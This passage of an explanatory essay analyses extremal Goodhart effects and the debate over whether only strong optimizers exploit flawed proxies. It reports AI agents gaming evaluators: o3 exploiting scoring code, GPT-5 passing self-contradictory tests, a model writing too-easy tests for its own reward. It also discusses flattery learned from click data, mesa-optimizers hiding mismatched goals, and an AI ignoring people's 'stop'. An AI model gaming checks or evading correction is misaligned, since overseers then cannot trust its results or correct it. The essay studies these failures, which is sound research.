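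The attempts at refutation seem to help. On six other tasks, Guo and colleagues rescaled each result so that the worst version of the system scored 0 and the best scored 100. The full system averaged 77, the version without refutation averaged 36, and the version without control over when to explore and when to refine averaged 22. This scale can make small differences look large.

An exact checker can still test for something other than what researchers want. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues wanted a method for grids of every size but scored programs only on sizes that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for every perfect square, and its results on other sizes were inconsistent.

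In a problem about sums and products of sets of numbers, it slightly beat the expected growth rate on very large examples. The researchers concluded that the improvement would disappear at still larger sizes. U was measured correctly for every example, but V was about the growth rate in the limit. Lean leaves a similar gap because it can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

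### Planning with a learned model of the world

A chess program that looks ahead has the exact rules, so it can be wrong about how good a position is but not about which positions it can reach. A robot or other agent often has to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions. It plans by choosing the sequence of actions with the best predicted result, and this prediction is U.

The number of plans grows very quickly with their length. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a million ten-step plans. If all of them are equally good and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, the plan with the best prediction will look about 4.9 standard deviations better than it is. Dalal and colleagues trace this kind of overestimation to work by Thrun and Schwartz in 1993, and cite a 2021 study in which deeper tree search with a learned value estimate could make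 an agent perform worse.

Long plans have a second problem, because each prediction starts from the one before. A small chance of leaving the situations where the learned model is accurate soon adds up over many steps, as in the earlier example of an agent leaving a safe state. A planner that favors high predictions may leave those situations even more often, because the model's largest overestimates are likely to be outside them.

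In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, then used evolutionary search to find a policy that survived as long as possible inside the imitation. Some policies moved in a way that stopped the imitated monsters from shooting. When the imitation had very little randomness, the policy survived for an average of 2,086 time steps there but only 193 in the real game, which was worse than acting at random.

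Making the imitation more random was an effective remedy because it made exploits less reliable. At the best setting, the policy survived for 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. U had fallen by more than half, while V had risen more than fivefold. Too much randomness made the imitation so difficult that performance fell in both. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best setting because they could test policies in the real game.

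Another common precaution is to carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the result, and plan again. This stops errors from building up over many imagined steps. It doesn't help if the first action is harmful, or if the agent can't reverse what it has done.

### Agents that act over many steps

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn a long strategy without explicitly planning it. Ordinary training credits an action for rewards that arrive later, so it can reinforce a first step whose only use is to make a later exploit possible.

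In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method to prevent this called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgment of how useful it is likely to be later, not for what actually happens later.

Suppose an honest first step leads to a reward of 1 and a suspicious one leads to a reward of 3 through an exploit. Ordinary training favors the suspicious step. Under MONA, if the overseer rates the honest step at 0.8 and the suspicious one at 0.2, training favors the honest step, and the agent never reaches the point where the exploit is available.

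In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy. MONA avoided this and produced better programs, although they earned less of that reward.

The method doesn't stop single-step exploits. It also keeps the agent from learning good long-term strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize, so its results depend heavily on the overseer's foresight.

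Measured rates of evaluator exploitation vary widely between tasks. In June 2025, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7 percent of 1,087 runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in about 30 percent of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks. METR suggested that this might be because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks.

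*ImpossibleBench* (2025) used programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a program could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time on one version. That rate may not apply to ordinary tests, which a program can pass honestly.

An agent that can read its evaluator may also need much less search than the earlier calculations suggest. If it understands how the scoring works, it can sometimes find the error on its first attempt.

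## The argument that only strong or exploratory optimizers are at risk

Exact search for the most probable translation returned a blank about half the time, while beam search, which usually missed the maximum, translated well. Results like that suggest that extremal Goodhart is a problem only for unusually thorough searches. Put as an argument, the idea has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Proxies fail badly only far from ordinary cases.
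2. Current methods of training and sampling stay near ordinary cases.
3. Developers will build future systems in the same way.
4. So extremal Goodhart is a worry about a kind of optimizer that nobody needs to build.

The argument combines claims from different people. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker defend something close to the conclusion in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022). Quintin Pope defends the third premise and part of the second in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), and Nora Belrose has argued along similar lines.

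Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse*, by contrast, predicts that a powerful agent optimizing U, a proxy for the true value V, will seek out the places where U is higher than V. The agent needs no ill will to do this, since it looks for very high values of U and many of those are high because of an error.

### Training a system and searching with it

Writers on both sides use "optimizer" both for the training process, which adjusts a model's parameters so that its outputs score well, and for the trained model. The trained model may run a search of its own each time it is used, or it may produce an answer without searching. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, describes a direct optimizer as a system that chooses actions to maximize an objective while it runs, and an amortized optimizer as one that has learned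 a function from situations to answers. A chess program that examines thousands of continuations is a direct optimizer, and a network that outputs a good move without examining any is an amortized one.

Turner and Baker object to agents that look for whatever plan a grader would score highest. They imagine a mother who can make her son care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first the two versions of the boy behave alike. But the one who cares about ratings gradually finds flaws in his picture of his mother's judgment, and eventually discovers that some scribbles on a blackboard would get a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The one who cares about working hard also makes plans and compares them, but he has no reason to look for the scribbles because he isn't trying to get a high rating.

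This is a good argument about what an agent should want, but Turner and Baker say explicitly that it concerns the motives of a trained agent, not the use of grades in training. Most of the failures in language models described so far came from training. OpenAI suspected, for example, that training on users' clicks made one version of GPT-4o more likely to flatter them, which could happen even if the model didn't want a high score.

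Pope makes a similar distinction between what a language model does and what it wants. A model predicts text without wanting to, and one told that it can influence its future training texts doesn't simply choose the ones that are easiest to predict. That seems right, but a model can also exploit a proxy without wanting to.

### Whether bad failures are always far away

Developers test a proxy on ordinary cases, so they would probably notice and fix one that often failed badly there. The remaining error is mostly regressional, so the option with the highest proxy score U still has the highest expected true value V. *Goodhart's Curse* accepts this when U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated.

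It also contains a contrary example. An agent estimates the values of ten actions, with normally distributed errors. Five actions gain $10 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, yet the agent picks a losing action about 90 percent of the time. It loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 if it picked at random.

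This agent compared only ten numbers, and none of the actions was unusual. The one extreme thing was the winning estimate, typically around $100.

The standard remedy is to start from a prior and give noisy estimates less weight. If the agent knew the average value of the ten actions, how much their values vary and how noisy each estimate is, it would cut an estimate of $96 for one of the noisy actions to about −$3, while an estimate of $12 for one of the others would barely change. Yudkowsky replies that the prior and the noise levels may be wrong too, and that a wide enough search will find those errors. This problem is minor with ten actions but grows with the number of options.

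Two other examples count against the premise. The content recommender on a fixed budget started to do harm when U was 10 out of a possible 14, and a tiny misplaced reward for an intermediate step kept an agent from ever reaching its real goal.

So the premise is false as stated, but a weaker version is plausible, namely that the bad failures developers *miss* are usually far from the cases they tested. In that version, "far" means far from the proxy's training data, whereas people who say that training stays near ordinary cases usually mean that it stays near the base model. The argument works only where distance from the proxy's training data roughly matches distance from the base model, as it did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

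### Whether training stays near ordinary cases

Earlier results give this premise some support. Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the original model, and reinforcement learning moved models less than training on outside answers did.

Pope also argues that rewards reinforce only actions that have been tried. People like ice cream because they ate some, their reward circuits responded, and they became more inclined to eat it again. By the same reasoning, a model can't learn an exploit that it never tries, so the way to prevent bad habits is to avoid rewarding bad actions. Pope concedes that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned rewards whose exact shape they don't know. This is a large concession, because unknown errors in U cause the problem.

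Pope also rejects the comparison with computer security, where a defense that stops 99 percent of attacks soon stops almost none because the attackers adapt. Gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat a developer's method, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. He describes the optimizer as neutral. They disagree about how much a neutral process searches. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, gradient ascent implicitly selects from a large space even though it never lists the options, and it follows and amplifies upward errors. How far it gets depends on the details, and three kinds of training or search make the premise hard to maintain.

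### Many small updates

Suppose some trait of a model's answers, such as agreeableness, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and U keeps rewarding more of it. Each update raises the average by 0.1, which gives a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats from the previous model. A developer who adds up these divergences over a hundred updates gets 0.5 nats. But the average has moved by 10 standard deviations, and the KL divergence from the original model is 50 nats. Best-of-n would need more than 10²² draws to go that far.

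The developer could instead limit the total distance. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and ProRL periodically resets the penalty's reference model so that training can continue.

A better defense is to keep checking U during training. If people label new answers after every ten updates and the developer refits U, the model is never more than one standard deviation, or 0.5 nats, from answers that people have labeled. It can then move 50 nats from the base model while staying close to the proxy's training data. This works only if the judges are right about V, since judges who like being flattered will approve of each small step toward flattery.

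### Training on outputs already selected by U

In another common procedure, a model writes several answers to each prompt, the developer keeps the one with the highest U, the model learns to imitate the answers kept, and the process repeats. If the imitation is perfect, two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-16, because each of the four answers in the second round is already the best of four from the original model. After ten rounds, one answer from the model is as strongly selected as the best of about a million from the original. Each round moves the model at most 0.64 nats from the previous round's model, but after ten rounds it can be up to 12.9 nats from the original.

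In the three-answer example, best-of-4 was the setting that gave the highest average V, 0.84, so a developer might reasonably choose it. A second round with the same setting lowers the average to 0.76, and a third lowers it to 0.54, well below the untrained model's 0.74. After the third round, answer C makes up 73 percent of the answers, up from 2 percent at the start.

In practice, imitation is imperfect, which limits how much repeated selection can amplify very rare answers. If the first round uses 40,000 draws, an answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 4 percent chance of appearing. Repeated selection therefore amplifies traits that many answers share to some degree more readily than it finds isolated, unusual answers.

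This case also weakens the idea that amortized optimizers are safe because they resemble their training data. Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" points out that direct search can improve the data a network learns from, and that planners can use such networks to guide their search, as in AlphaGo. A network that faithfully imitates the results of a strong search stays close to its training data, but the search has already moved that data away from where it started.

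### A model that searches when it runs

Training by small local steps can also produce a model that plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls this mesa-optimization, where the learned model is itself an optimizer that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. Demski and Garrabrant warn that any search over a space rich enough to contain agents might find one. The agent's objective might differ from the one used in training, but the agent would have a reason to make the two appear to match.

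Demski's *Selection vs Control* questions whether the definition is too narrow. The definition covers selection, in which a system compares candidates, but excludes control, in which a system steers events as they happen, as a rocket's guidance system does. A controller doesn't list options to compare, but it can still end up far from where it started.

Distance from the base model can be uninformative about this risk. Suppose a base model already responds to a request for a trading strategy by thinking of 1,000 ideas, scoring each on projected profit and submitting the best. With no further training, its KL divergence from the base model is zero, but the distribution of strategies it submits is 5.9 nats from the distribution of its individual ideas. If someone checked the profit projections only on typical ideas, the submitted strategies are already well outside the cases on which U was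 reliable.

The model also might not be searching for high U. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that training doesn't reliably instill the specified objective, even when the specification is good. There may then be one gap between V and U and another between U and whatever the model pursues, and careful tests of U would not reveal the second gap.

A commenter on Turner and Baker's essay objected that people will have to find a safe way to get the benefits of planning. Turner answered that agents can keep planning but need to avoid making a grader's output their goal, because the grader would then have to be right about every plan the agent could come up with. An agent that compares three plans takes on little error, whatever its goals. If errors are normally distributed, the best-looking of three equally good plans is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking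 of a million by about 4.9.

Pope also argues that a system's robustness depends on whether it moves toward or away from inputs that would corrupt it. Enough pain or exhaustion could make almost anyone act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values, because people try to avoid such situations. Pope notes that ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations toward prompts that would make it break its own rules.

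This defense should hold for errors the agent recognizes, but it protects less against errors that seem correct to the agent. If training has taught a model that flattery is a way of being helpful, the model has no reason to avoid flattery and will include it in its plans. Turner and Baker show that planning doesn't have to involve searching for a grader's mistakes, but not that the values a model learns will be free of mistakes that ordinary planning runs into once the model's circumstances change.

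### Whether future systems will be built the same way

Pope argues for continuity based on which methods had worked by 2023. Researchers had tried networks that edit their own parameters, learned optimizers that optimize themselves, and evolutionary search for better architectures, but these mostly didn't work very well. When a new method did succeed, it was usually compatible with existing ones. For example, a developer could apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to an architecture that evolutionary search had found.

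In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) objects that a future AI might work more like a brain. It could figure out something important just by thinking, and it would keep learning after deployment, so earlier safety experiments would no longer describe it. Belrose replied in the comments that the case for optimism doesn't depend on language models, only on developers being able to adjust a system's internals directly. Belrose added that developers can include continued learning in their experiments.

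Pope and Belrose also expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next. If so, U might improve as fast as the search does. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, answered that this follows only if each generation can make the next one share its aims. Safeguards that only prevent disaster while people use the AI for work might not carry over to the next generation.

The systems of 2026 support Pope's prediction that methods would combine, but they weaken the overall argument. Pope defended a mixture of pretraining and small amounts of reinforcement learning, but Verma's search agent trained for more than 1,300 steps, and EPOCH runs an evolutionary search that uses a language model.

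Combining search methods also lets them reach rarer outputs. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of one in a million. Reinforcement learning finds it and doubles its odds ten times, to about one in a thousand. If best-of-1,000 sampling is then applied to the trained model, the exploit appears among the samples 63 percent of the time. Either method alone would produce it in at most about one in a thousand answers.

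The argument needs current methods to stay near ordinary cases and developers to keep using them, but it runs into trouble on either reading of "current methods". If the term means short training runs and modest sampling, these may well stay near ordinary cases, but developers have already moved beyond them. Developers probably will keep using current methods if the term includes long training runs and agents that search, but then the methods don't stay near ordinary cases.

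The conclusion might still be true in a narrower sense, since developers don't have to run a strong search on a weak proxy. They could reserve strong searches for problems with exact checkers and use milder optimization elsewhere. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* includes the objection that mild optimization only weakens the optimizer's curse, and that safety would require a finite limit on how far things can go wrong. A quantilizer provides such a limit, but only relative to a base distribution that is already safe enough.

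Neth considers a simpler policy called "chill optimization", in which the developer optimizes U until V starts to fall, then stops and looks for a better U. The developer only has to notice whether V is rising or falling, not measure it exactly. But the policy only works if the damage is visible and reversible and the system lets people switch it off.

Yudkowsky doubts that an AI's own caution would be enough. An AI might have a flawed formal target that defines human values in terms of human brains. While it knows little about brains, it is unsure what people want, so it listens when they tell it not to kill the housecat. Later it scans a brain, becomes certain, and concludes that the target calls for giving everyone heroin. Only its ignorance had kept it from reaching this conclusion earlier, and it now learns nothing new from people shouting "stop".

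### What depends on the search and what doesn't

Extremal Goodhart occurs when U and V diverge in some region and a search reaches that region. The divergence can exist for a proxy learned by any method.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about neglected goods assumes nothing about the route a search takes, so it covers cautious and reckless optimizers alike. It does assume that the search converges on a state that maximizes U. Neth notes in discussing the theorem that any claim about a run that stops early requires assumptions about the optimizer.

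The risk also depends on how developers use U. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a learned helper if the helper supplies its training signal, or if the system understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely when the system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as with a tool that only inspects the model, so a network that is safe as a monitor could be unsafe as a reward.

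Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, but he offered one clue. Making people happy would produce more smiles than usual, so maximizing happiness (V) also raises the number of smiles (U), but maximizing smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces, where V is zero. The results on heavy tails, dependent errors and scarce resources have since identified some of the conditions, but none covers every kind of search.

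### Evidence that would separate the two views

One useful experiment would hold the model and U fixed and vary only the number of plans the model considers, from one to perhaps 10,000. It would compare two agents, one trained to get the highest grade and the other trained to do the task, and measure V separately. If Turner and Baker are right, V should eventually fall for the first agent but keep rising or level off for the second. If V falls for both at about the same point, training an agent to do the task offers little protection against errors in the plans' scores.

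Researchers could test Pope's account of learning by planting a loophole with a known base probability and recording every time the model samples it. If he is right, the model should exploit the loophole more often only after training has rewarded that exploit or a similar one. A model that used unfamiliar loopholes without such earlier rewards would be evidence of a more general tendency to pursue high scores. GPT-5's 76 percent pass rate on tests that contradicted their instructions may be a sign of that tendency, but the result doesn't show what its training had rewarded.

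Yudkowsky expects a more powerful AI to find smaller loopholes in the same U, but Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy was no better at exploiting a proxy. However, they compared only two sizes, and neither model planned. Comparing agents across a wide range of ability would be more informative, especially if the agents couldn't see the scoring code. Otherwise, the stronger agents might do more damage simply because they are better at reading it.
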